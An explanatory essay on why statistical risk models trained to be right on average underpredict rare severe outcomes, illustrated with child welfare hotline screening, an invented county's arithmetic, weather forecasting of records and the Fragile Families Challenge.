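# Why models fitted to the average miss severe cases, and what that means for public decisions

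## What does a model trained on averages predict, and what is a severe case?

A worker on a child abuse hotline takes reports from teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours, and decides which reports the agency should investigate. Child welfare agencies call this screening. US agencies received about 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal statistics of the same name.

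Since 2016 some agencies have also given the worker a risk score, a number that a statistical model computes from the family's records. Hospitals and police forces use similar models to decide which patients or victims get attention first. Most of these models are built to be right on average. The cases an agency most needs to catch, such as a child whom a parent will kill, are rare and far from the average, so a model can be right on average and still miss most of them.

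Most American child welfare agencies still use manual checklists, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF). ACF wants that to change and is funding pilots of predictive models in the states and other jurisdictions listed in OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026).

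### What a risk score adds

The Irish Examiner's *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?* describes one call to the hotline in Pittsburgh. A preschool teacher reported that a three-year-old had talked about a male friend of her mother's who hurt his head and was bleeding and shaking on the floor. The teacher had seen on the news that the mother's boyfriend had died of an overdose in the home. It is hard to tell from a call like that how much danger the child is in, so the screener searched the county's database for the family.

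Those searches are slow. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the records open to screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Each case has hundreds of data fields, covering earlier child welfare contact, criminal history and more for every adult and child on the report. The county's tool condenses them into one number from 1 to 20, intended mainly for calls that are vague or incomplete. The county's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day. Before the tool was introduced, they chose to investigate nearly half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). "Risk" here means the model's own score, so these figures show that screeners and the model disagreed, but don't by themselves show who was right.

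The score mostly adds information about the household's history. In the field experiment in *Better Together* (2025), child protection workers heard the full account of the call read aloud before anyone looked at the score, and most of the tool's predictive power came from the household's past involvement with child protection. A child with a long file would probably get a high score even if today's allegation fell outside the legal definition of abuse. A serious allegation about a child with little or no file is more worrying, because the score would probably be low. The Child Welfare League of America (CWLA, 2026) counts 376,818 first-time victims among the 532,228 children whom agencies identified as victims in 2024. Some of those families will have had earlier unsubstantiated reports, but others have very little on record, so the worker has to rely mostly on the call.

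### Fitting a regression model

A regression model is a formula, fitted to past cases, that turns what an agency knows about a case into a predicted outcome or probability. To build one, an analyst records the inputs and the outcome of each past case. The inputs are what the agency knew at the time of the report, such as the number of earlier reports or the age of the youngest child. The outcome is what happened afterwards. For the first version of the Allegheny tool, the developers used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and 800 possible inputs.

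The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

predicted harm = b₀ + b₁ × (earlier reports) + b₂ × (age of youngest child) + …

Fitting a model means choosing its weights b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. This requires a loss function, a rule that scores the model's errors. The most common rule for numerical outcomes is squared error, which is the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes multiplied by itself. A computer adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all the past cases as small as it can. Because the error is squared, an error of 4 points gives a loss of 16, while an error of 40 gives a loss of 1,600. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), this encourages the model to avoid large errors but can also make it too sensitive to unusual data.

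Minimizing squared error doesn't produce a model that predicts severe cases well, even though squaring gives large misses extra weight. Suppose ten families have identical inputs, and nine later have a harm score of 10 while one has a score of 50. The formula must give all ten the same prediction. If it predicts 10, the total squared error is 1,600, all from the one severe case. If it predicts 50, the total is 14,400, all from the other nine. The total is smallest, at 1,440, when the prediction is 14, the average of the ten scores. That prediction is 4 points too high for nine of the families and 36 points too low for the tenth.

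As in the example, the mean minimizes squared error for any group of cases with the same inputs. If their outcomes are y₁ to yₙ, the total squared error of a single prediction c is Σ(yᵢ − c)². Its slope is −2Σ(yᵢ − c), which is zero only when c is the mean of the outcomes. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, give the general result that, whatever the shape of the data, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs, which statisticians call the conditional mean. A straight-line formula fitted to minimize squared error may only approximate this mean, and a large neural network fitted the same way can get closer to it.

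Many public agencies want a probability instead of a harm score because the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether a child suffered a critical injury within two years. The standard tool is logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum z as before, then converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss function also changes. It is −log p if the event happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss.

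A predicted probability is an average over reports with the same inputs, even when it is read as a judgement about one family. Suppose 1,000 reports have identical inputs and 3 of them end in a critical injury. If the model predicts a probability p for each, the total logistic loss is −3 log p − 997 log(1 − p), which is smallest where 3/p = 997/(1 − p), or p = 0.003. The model therefore predicts 0.3% for all 1,000 reports, including the 3 that end in a critical injury. This is the mean of the outcomes when each injury counts as 1 and every other report as 0. According to a lemma in *cc-Shapley* (2026), minimising either squared error or logistic loss gives the conditional mean, which is the probability when the outcome is yes or no.

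Screeners usually see a score derived from the predicted probability rather than the probability itself. Allegheny's developers sorted the predicted probabilities into twenty equal-sized bands, so a score of 20 puts a child in roughly the top twentieth of predicted risk, however high or low that risk is. The probability is the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a proxy outcome, a more common, recorded event that developers train a model on in place of the harm itself.

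### Rare, extreme and badly measured

A severe case is one with an extremely harmful outcome, such as a death or a life-threatening injury. People often call such cases outliers, but that word conflates three different properties. A case can be rare, meaning it seldom happens; extreme, meaning it lies near the end of a scale; or badly measured, meaning the record differs from what happened.

Any of these can occur without the others. A report about triplets is rare, but there may be nothing very wrong in the home. Life-threatening illness is extreme, but it occurs every day in an intensive care unit. Neglect is the most common form of maltreatment (65.4% in the 2024 figures that CWLA reproduces, against 15.7% for physical abuse), but two workers may well disagree about whether a given home is neglectful.

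Rare outcomes are not necessarily important ones, and a standard loss function doesn't account for importance. *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression* (Avelino, Cavalcanti and Cruz, 2025) points out that standard regression treats all outcome values as equally important, while learning algorithms tend to follow the common values and neglect the rare ones. The paper describes a separate "relevance" score, from 0 to 1, that an analyst can assign to each outcome value. For nitrogen dioxide in the air, relevance is 0 at the annual guideline of 40 micrograms per cubic metre and 1 at the hourly limit of 150. Those thresholds come from a European directive, so they don't depend on how often the readings occur. When nobody can supply such thresholds, the usual automatic method gives the highest relevance to values far from the median in either direction. This confuses rarity with importance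 again, because an unusually harmless case can count as much as an unusually harmful one.

Severe child abuse is rare, extreme and badly measured. The federal figures for 2024 include 1,773 deaths, about one for every 300 identified victims and one for every 2,500 referrals. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, gives several reasons for the bad measurement. Professionals often disagree about what counts as maltreatment, so the data depend on who recorded them. Most maltreatment never reaches an agency; Munro cites an estimate that only 10% of cases in England do. And when an agency removes a child because the danger looks too great, nobody finds out what would have happened at home.

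Munro also cites an example from the social work researcher Philip Gillingham. A form asks whether a caregiver uses illegal drugs, yes or no. A parent who occasionally smokes marijuana after the children are asleep is recorded the same way as a parent who injects heroin several times a day. If the rest of their records match, the model must give both families the same prediction, somewhere between two very different risks.

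Even the count of deaths is uncertain. The federal total fell from 1,979 in 2023 to 1,773 in 2024, but Marie Cohen argues in Child Welfare Monitor that neither the annual totals nor the decline is a believable measure of how many children died from maltreatment.

NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, leaves the analyst to decide how far from the rest a data point must be to count as an outlier. It notes that outliers are often bad data and often carry valuable information. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations* (2021), an engineering standard, gives firmer guidance on what to do with them. If the experimenter knows that a procedure went wrong, they should discard the value even if it looks normal, though they may correct and keep it if a reliable correction exists. If the value is just an extreme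 result of natural variation, the analyst should keep it and treat it like any other.

That standard was developed for repeated measurements of the same material, where a stray reading is usually a nuisance. Reports of child abuse describe different families, and an outlier may be exactly the kind of case child protection exists for. A child's age recorded as 150 is a typing error. A harm score five times the average may also be a typing error, or it may record a child's death. An analyst can't tell which from the score's distance from the other points, so someone has to read the case file.

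### An invented county

Agencies differ in their laws, records and definitions, so the arithmetic below uses one fictional county with invented figures.

- It receives 10,000 reports a year, each about a different family.
- 20 of those reports end in a child's death or critical injury. These are the severe cases.
- It has enough staff to give 500 families priority.
- Each report also has a harm score, which staff assign afterwards. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean, is also 10. A severe case scores 50.

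The size is realistic enough. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that Allegheny's hotline records about 15,000 calls a year. A harm score of 50 is four standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one report in 10,000 would score that high, but the county has 20 such reports. Its scores must therefore be lopsided, with most reports bunched at the low end and a long tail of worse ones. An analyst who assumed a bell curve would have good reason to suspect that the 20 high scores were typing errors.

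The base rate is how common the outcome is in the population the model scores, which in this county is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Munro calls it the figure people most often overlook or misunderstand when they judge a prediction. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of severe cases that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be severe. If the county gives priority to the 500 highest-scoring families and 8 of the 20 severe cases are among them, sensitivity is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and precision is 8 out of 500, or 1.6%.

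Sensitivity and precision both depend on the cutoff the county chooses, but AUC ("area under the curve") does not. AUC is the chance that one of the 20 severe cases, chosen at random, has a higher score than one of the other 9,980 reports, also chosen at random. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cancer model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extremely high risk appear safe, but would not change the AUC.

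Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, reveals that kind of mistake. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the cases scored 10% have the outcome. But a model that gave every report in the county the same 0.2% would also be well calibrated, and it would be useless for choosing 500 families. Van Calster and colleagues add that good ranking and good calibration together don't establish that a model should be used, because neither measure accounts for how much worse it is to miss a severe case than to raise a false alarm.

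## Why are predictions too low for the worst cases?

For the ten families with identical records, the prediction with the smallest squared error was 14, which was 36 points too low for the one severe case. Across a whole caseload, a model will also tend to predict too little harm for the cases that turn out worst, however accurate its averages are. The size of the shortfall depends mainly on R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model's predictions account for.

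### Predictions vary less than outcomes

Even the conditional mean, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error, leaves some variance behind, namely the differences between families whose records look the same. The law of total variance says how the pieces add up:

variance of outcomes = variance of the conditional means + average variance among cases with the same inputs

The last term can't be negative, so if a model predicts conditional means, its predictions vary less than the outcomes do, unless the inputs determine the outcome exactly. For such a model, R² is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the outcomes.

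In the invented county, harm scores have a standard deviation of 10, so their variance is 100. Suppose the model's R² is 0.2. Its predictions then have a variance of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5. The remaining 80 is variation among families with the same records. The severe cases score 50, but very few predictions will be close to that.

### The slope equals R²

To see what the model predicts for the worst cases, plot every report with its true outcome along the bottom and its prediction up the side, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of that line is the covariance of predictions and outcomes divided by the variance of the outcomes. Each outcome is the prediction plus an error. The errors average zero at every level of prediction, so they are uncorrelated with the predictions, and the covariance is just the variance of the predictions. Hence

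slope = variance of predictions ÷ variance of outcomes = R²

The line passes through the mean of both quantities, so for cases with a true outcome of y it gives an average prediction of

mean + R² × (y − mean)

The average prediction for the county's severe cases is 10 + 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 18, which is 32 points too low. Families who score 0 get an average prediction of 8, which is too high. An R² of 0.5 would raise the average prediction for the severe cases to 30, and an R² of 0.8 would raise it to 42, which is still 8 points too low.

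Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the same slope for ordinary least squares and check it on simulated data. In one set-up, the inputs accounted for two thirds of the variance and the slope averaged 0.669. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise reduced the inputs' share to one third and the slope to 0.335. Results from real data can also come close to the formula. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, predicted household wealth from satellite images of about 69,000 survey locations in 30 African countries. Their models had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76 and an average slope of 0.79.

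The line is exact only if the average prediction rises in a straight line with the outcome, as it does when predictions and outcomes jointly follow a normal distribution. The county's scores are lopsided, so the line is only the best straight-line approximation, and the true average prediction for its 20 severe cases could be well above or below 18.

The line can be especially far off for those 20 cases because they have so little influence on it. They contribute only 3.2 of the 100 points of variance (20 × 40² ÷ 10,000). A model that predicted 50 for all 20 of them and 9.9 for everyone else would be very useful, but its R² would be only about 0.03, and the line would put the average prediction for a severe case at 11.3 instead of 50. Another model might reach an R² of 0.2 just by distinguishing mild cases from moderate ones, without predicting unusually high values for the 20.

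One part of the result holds for any shape of data. If a model predicts conditional means, its average prediction for the cases with outcomes above any cutoff can't be higher than their average outcome. This is because the outcomes of cases with the same prediction average exactly that prediction, so the ones above the cutoff must average at least as much.

### The same result for probabilities

When the outcome is yes or no, the plot has only two columns of points, and the line passes through the average prediction in each. Its slope is the average predicted probability for cases with the outcome minus the average for cases without it. For a calibrated model, this difference again equals R².

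Suppose the county's model produces just two probabilities. The 500 families with priority, 8 of whom turn out to be severe cases, all get 1.6%. The other 9,500, 12 of whom turn out to be severe cases, all get 0.13%. Both probabilities match the observed rates, so the model is well calibrated. But its average probability for the 20 severe cases, all of which ended in a death or critical injury, is only 0.72%, compared with 0.20% for everyone else. Its R² is about 0.005.

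### Biased given the outcome, unbiased given the prediction

If five reports have identical inputs, and four end with a harm score of 10 and one with a score of 50, the model predicts their average, 18, for each. Someone who checks all the cases with a prediction of 18 will find that the outcomes also average 18 and conclude that the model is unbiased. But if they select from the same families only those with an outcome of 50, they will find that the model predicted 18 and conclude that it is badly biased.

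The screener is in the first position, with a prediction but no outcome yet. An inquiry into a child's death is in the second, with the outcome already known. Calibration concerns only the first kind of bias, so predictions that are too low for the worst cases aren't evidence of poor calibration.

Francis Galton described this pattern in 1886, using the heights of parents and their adult children. Very tall parents had children who were taller than average, but on average not as tall as the parents. The reverse is also true, and very tall adults have parents who are, on average, closer to normal height. Galton called this regression towards the mean (at first "towards mediocrity"), which gave the statistical method of regression its name.

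*Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (Dobbels, Baes and colleagues, 2019) explains why this happens. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the infrared light from 4,333 galaxies, and the properties of the dust that emits it, from light at shorter wavelengths. The average error was close to zero, but the predictions were too low for the largest values, most noticeably for dust temperature, where R² was only 0.46. In their account, one part of an outcome depends on the inputs and another doesn't. When the outcome is extreme, both parts have usually pushed it in the same direction, but the network can predict only the first. For a child, the second part might be a violent partner who moved in last week, or just bad luck. Dobbels and colleagues conclude that this is not a bias and that nobody should correct for it.

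Errors in the inputs also count as missing information. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, works out the effect for a model with one input. If the true values of the input have standard deviation s and the measurement errors have standard deviation e, the slope shrinks by the factor

1 ÷ (1 + (e/s)²)

A measurement error a tenth the size of the true spread lowers the fitted slope by 1%, while an error as large as the true spread halves it. Training on more cases doesn't fix this, but measuring the same thing several ways helps. In Ting's simulations of noisy starlight, the fitted slope was 0.63 times the true slope with 10 related measurements and 0.85 times with 100.

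Ting calls this a systematic bias, but in the simplest case, where the outcome depends only on that one input, the factor is just the model's R² again. The yes-or-no box for a caregiver's drug use is probably a severe example. A better question might distinguish the occasional marijuana smoker from the daily heroin user, but collecting ten times as many forms wouldn't.

Judging a model only by its worst cases can lead to choosing the wrong model. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with 10,000 simulated outcomes and three forecasts. The first made the best possible use of the information, the second always predicted the mean, and the third added 2.5 to every prediction of the first. Over all the outcomes, the mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96, so the exaggerated third forecast was the worst. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, they were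 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the exaggerated forecast had the lowest error.

A forecaster who expects to be judged only on the disasters that happen has a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that nobody checks the forecast if the predicted disaster doesn't happen, and the forecaster gets the credit if it does. If the invented county judged its model by squared error on the 20 severe cases alone, the winning model would predict 50 for all 10,000 reports. Lerch and colleagues mention a real case in which an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

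### What makes a model worse than it need be

Some shortfalls are flaws in the model. Its predictions for high-risk families can be too low even given the information it has, and this shows up as poor calibration. If reports with a prediction of 18 have outcomes that average 25, the model is wrong about them and the developers should fix it.

One common cause is a shrinkage penalty. Developers often add a term to the loss function that penalises large weights, to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. This pulls the weights towards zero and the predictions towards the mean. A moderate penalty usually reduces the error on new cases, but a heavy one makes the predicted differences between families too small.

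Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, trained four kinds of model on the same 100 simulated cases and tested them on 100 new ones. When the true relationship was linear, the slope of predictions on outcomes was 0.61 for kernel ridge regression and 0.44 for the lasso, which both use shrinkage penalties. It was 0.32 for XGBoost and 0.25 for a random forest, which both combine many decision trees. All four models had the same inputs, so missing information can't explain the differences. XGBoost's slope on the training data was 0.98, so a developer who checked only that data would have seen almost nothing wrong.

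Having few examples in the tail makes this worse. Pettersson and colleagues give the example of a place with a wealth score of 80, when the training data contain only one such place and thousands with scores around 70. The model will pull its prediction towards 70, because there is little evidence that the one high value isn't an accident. The county's model has 20 severe cases a year to learn from, and if their records differ, there may be only one or two of each kind.

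The third cause is specific to logistic regression. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) showed that the method underestimates the probability of rare events when the data contain few of them. Suppose a single input tends to be higher in severe cases. Thousands of ordinary cases show accurately how high it can go without a severe outcome. Because there are only a handful of severe cases, they probably don't include any with the lowest inputs at which severe outcomes can occur, so the data make severe cases look more distinct from ordinary ones than they are. The model then underestimates the probability that a case with an input in between is severe.

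For a simple model with one input, whose weight is held at 1, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in the constant b₀:

(π − 0.5) ÷ (n × π × (1 − π))

Here n is the number of cases and π is the share that are events. When events are rare, the error is close to −1 ÷ (2 × number of events), so the number of severe cases matters far more than the number of reports. With the county's 20 severe cases, the error is about −0.025, so the model would predict roughly 0.195% when the true probability is 0.2%. With only 2 severe cases in 1,000 reports, the error would be −0.25 and the prediction would be about 0.16%. A model with many inputs may well do worse.

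King and Zeng's correction has two steps. The analyst first estimates the bias in the weights and subtracts it, which also makes the weights less variable. The analyst then adds a little to each small probability to allow for uncertainty about the weights. In King and Zeng's comparisons, an alternative by the statistician David Firth, which makes the correction during fitting, gave almost identical answers.

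These corrections are easy and worth making when events are few, but rare-event bias doesn't account for most of the shortfall. It disappears as the number of events grows, but predictions still regress towards the mean however much data the agency collects. The bias mainly affects the model's constant, which is the same for every family, so removing the bias will hardly change which families rank highest.

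### Stretching the predictions outward

Some researchers need predictions that are right on average for each true outcome. In brain-age studies, a model predicts a person's age from a brain scan, and researchers treat the gap between predicted and actual age as a sign of the brain's condition. An ordinary model underestimates old people's ages, so their brains tend to look healthier than they are. Because the researchers already know each person's actual age, the bias that matters to them is the average error among people of the same actual age.

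In their 2024 paper, Lee and Chen correct this bias during fitting. They divide the training cases into people older and younger than the average, and require the mean prediction in each group to equal that group's mean age. They tested this on scans of people aged 45 to 82 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. For the oldest quarter, kernel ridge regression had predicted ages 6.3 years too low on average, and the correction reduced this to almost nothing. But the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error for one person, rose from 6.1 to 10.8 years. Lee and Chen call such increases "not critical" given the improvement in the tails, which seems generous for a sample spanning only 37 years.

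Their 2026 method, outcome-calibrated regression, is simpler. It minimises squared error while requiring the regression line of predictions on outcomes to have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. For a linear model with a constant term, the solution multiplies each ordinary prediction's distance from the mean by 1/R².

In the county, 1/R² is 5, so a prediction of 18 becomes 10 + 5 × 8 = 50. With this change, severe cases get the right prediction on average. But the reports that were originally predicted at 18 still have an average outcome of 18, and the screener now sees 50 beside each of them. A prediction of 6 becomes −10, which isn't a possible harm score.

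The stretch also multiplies the expected squared error by 1/R². The original predictions had a variance of 20 and an expected squared error of 80. The stretched predictions have a variance of 500 and a covariance with the outcomes of 100, so their expected squared error is 500 + 100 − 2 × 100 = 400. Predicting 10 for every family in the county would give an error of 100. Lee and Chen's simulations are consistent with this. When the slope was 0.335, the correction raised the mean squared error from 0.99 to 3.01, about twice the error from ignoring the inputs.

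Stretching makes more sense for comparing groups. If an agency uses predicted harm to test whether a prevention programme works, averaging largely cancels out the errors for individual families but doesn't remove the shrinkage. A slope of 0.5 would make the programme look half as effective as it was. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) similarly warns that when economists pull noisy estimates towards a common mean and then try to explain the differences between them, the effects they find shrink by the same factor.

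Pettersson and colleagues designed their corrections for comparisons of this kind. The simpler one measures the slope and intercept on cases held back from training, then adjusts the predictions to reverse their effect. In simulations with known treatment effects, the slope of estimated effects against true effects was 0.535 without correction and 1.008 with it. They also tried changing the loss function to penalise bias in any fifth of the wealth range. This raised the slope of individual predictions from 0.79 to 0.99, but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

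Removing the bias can still leave an estimate too noisy to use. Lee and Chen used outcome-calibrated predictions to estimate an association whose true size was 0.5. Across their set-ups, the average estimate ranged from 0.26 to 0.66, but the standard deviation of the individual estimates ranged from 0.6 to 3.3.

### Does stretching find more severe cases?

Suppose the county gives priority to the 500 reports with the highest predictions. Multiplying every prediction's distance from the mean by five leaves the reports in the same order, so the same 500 families get priority, with the same 8 severe cases among them, and sensitivity, precision and AUC don't change. A score like Allegheny's, which only places each report in one of twenty equal bands, wouldn't change for any family.

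Stretching does make a difference if the county uses a fixed cutoff. Suppose it gives priority to any family with a predicted harm score of 30 or more. If the predictions follow a bell curve, almost no reports reach 30 before stretching. Afterwards, about 1,860 do, because every original prediction of at least 14 becomes 30 or more. Those reports will almost certainly include more of the severe cases. But the county could get the same list by lowering its cutoff to 14, and it has staff for only 500 families.

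Weather forecasting offers a real example of this trade. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. Developers typically train AI weather models to minimise squared or absolute error, which favours middling predictions. The physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so nothing pulls it towards the average. For heat records over land, the results were:

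| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based (HRES) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physics-based model missed the fewest records, but it also forecast many more of them, and most of those forecasts were wrong. Biegert and colleagues assessed separately how well each model distinguished record weather from ordinary weather and how well its predictions were calibrated. They found that all four models contained roughly the same information about extremes and that most of the difference came from calibration. The physics-based model generally came first on a score that counted only the records that happened, but at longer range it did considerably worse than all three AI models on a score that also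 penalised false alarms.

A correction that isn't a uniform stretch could in principle reorder the cases. Lee and Chen's constrained kernel model is one such correction, but they tested its bias and error, not whether it ranked the oldest people highest, so their results give no reason to expect better detection. The county needs a different ranking to find more than 8 of its 20 severe cases with the same 500 places. More informative records could provide one. A different way of fitting the model might too, such as giving severe cases extra weight or predicting a high quantile instead of the mean.

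## How many severe cases could any model find, and how is that measured?

A better ranking might find more than 8 of the invented county's 20 severe cases, but how many more depends on how rare severe cases are and how closely the records are related to what happens later.

### What a low base rate does to precision

Munro gives an example of a fairly accurate tool that flags 90% of abusive families (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the others (its specificity). If 10 families in every 100 are abusive, the tool flags 9 of them and 18 of the other 90, so only one flag in three is right. If 40 in every 100 are abusive, the same tool flags 36 of them and 12 of the other 60, so three flags in four are right.

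Only 20 of the county's 10,000 reports are severe cases, a base rate of 0.2%. Munro's tool would flag 18 of them and 1,996 of the other 9,980 reports, so fewer than one in 100 flagged reports would be severe. The county has staff for only 500 of those 2,014 families. To catch the same 18 severe cases within that limit, the tool would have to clear about 95% of the other reports instead of 80%.

The county's own model catches 8 of the 20 severe cases (40%), with a precision of 1.6%. Picking 500 families at random would catch one on average. A perfect model would catch all 20, but its precision would be only 4%, because there are 500 places and 20 severe cases. So a precision of 1.6% doesn't show that the model is bad.

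It does mean staff give priority to about 60 other families for each severe case they reach. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what priority involves. A visit from a support worker is much less intrusive than removing a child. But even keeping a record of a family can do harm. Munro describes a head teacher who, during an English trial of a national children's database, illegally used it to reject every applicant known to social services.

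### From R² to the number of severe cases found

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give a formula for sensitivity when an agency has a fixed number of places. Let α be the share of people the agency can reach and β the share it is trying to find. If predictions and outcomes jointly follow a normal distribution, then

sensitivity = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) ÷ β

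Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a cutoff on the bell curve, ρ is the square root of R², and Φ₂ is the probability that a person is beyond both cutoffs, with a prediction among the worst α and an outcome among the worst β. The formula also works for lopsided outcomes whose logarithms follow a bell curve, if R² is measured on the logarithms.

For the county, α is 5% and β is 0.2%. The formula gives:

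| R² | Severe cases found, of 20 | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 3.4 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 40% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 79% | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 19.9 | 99% | 4.0% |

These are rough guides, because the worst cases may not follow the same pattern as the rest. A model could find all 20 severe cases and still have an R² of about 0.03 if it recognised only those cases.

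An agency can also find more severe cases by adding places. Under the same formula, 100 more places would find about 0.8 more severe cases a year in the county, while one more percentage point of R² would find about 0.3. The better choice depends on what each costs. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues made this comparison using records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, with the aim of finding those who would become long-term unemployed. There too, adding places usually helped more than a similar improvement in prediction, except when the model explained almost none or almost all of the variation. Their measure does not penalize false alarms, which seems reasonable for offers of help with finding work but much less reasonable for child abuse investigations.

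### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how high R² can go when models predict families' life outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000 that deliberately included a large share of unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families and often visited their homes between the child's birth and age 9, which produced 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

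The organisers had also collected data at age 15 but hadn't yet released them. They picked six outcomes from that wave: the child's grade average and "grit" (perseverance), whether the household had suffered material hardship or been evicted, and whether a parent had been laid off or had received job training. They gave participants the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning.

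The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did only slightly worse than the winning entries and beat many others. Three of its variables described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9.

The teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. All the teams did badly on the same few families, usually those far from the average, such as families of children with very high or very low grades. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were large for families that experienced the event and small for the rest. Any model that predicts averages will produce this pattern. The Challenge also showed that 160 attempts with different methods hardly changed which families were hard to predict.

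*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that 6% of the training families had been evicted, while 21% had a layoff and 23% had job training, which makes the R² of 0.05 for eviction hard to compare with the other two. A low R² can also be misleading, since the invented county's model catches 40% of severe cases with an R² of only about 0.005 for the yes-or-no outcome. The results for grades and hardship are easier to interpret, and they suggest that the county's assumed R² of 0.2 for harm scores is about as high as one could expect from data like these.

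Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. For the median outcome, a regression with a single variable came within 0.01 of the complex procedure's R². The most predictable outcomes included height, weight and whether the parents were married.

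Scales combining several questions were also easier to predict than single items, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02, probably because chance variation in the single items partly cancels out. A critical injury is a single event, so its chance variation doesn't cancel out in this way.

None of this directly measures how well an agency could predict severe abuse. Cantrell and colleagues list differences that could make an agency's predictions more or less accurate. Agencies have records on many more families and often predict only weeks or months ahead, while these models predicted six years ahead. But the survey has much richer information about each family. Its test families also came from the same years as its training families, while an agency has to apply a model to later years, when the old patterns may no longer hold.

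### Why some of the error can't be removed

When a model does badly, its developers may have failed to learn what the data could tell them, or the data may not contain the answer. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two:

expected squared error = average variance among cases with the same inputs + average squared gap between the prediction and the conditional mean

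The first term is irreducible error, which no method can lower without new inputs or a different task. The second is learning error, which more cases or a better method can reduce.

The county's model, with an R² of 0.2, leaves an expected squared error of 80. If the best possible model using the same records had an R² of 0.3, 70 of that 80 would be irreducible and 10 would be learning error. By the formula above, removing all the learning error would raise the number of severe cases found from 8 to about 11. Finding the other 9 would require more places or different information.

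To find the source of the error in the Challenge, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many children whose grades were far from the winning model's prediction. Some had been affected by events after age 9, when the input data ended. Bella's father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began struggling at school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 and he reported 1.75, but his grades recovered once his mother made him work upstairs.

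In other cases the survey missed something or measured it too crudely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and no survey question covered that. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options, but the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her grades averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

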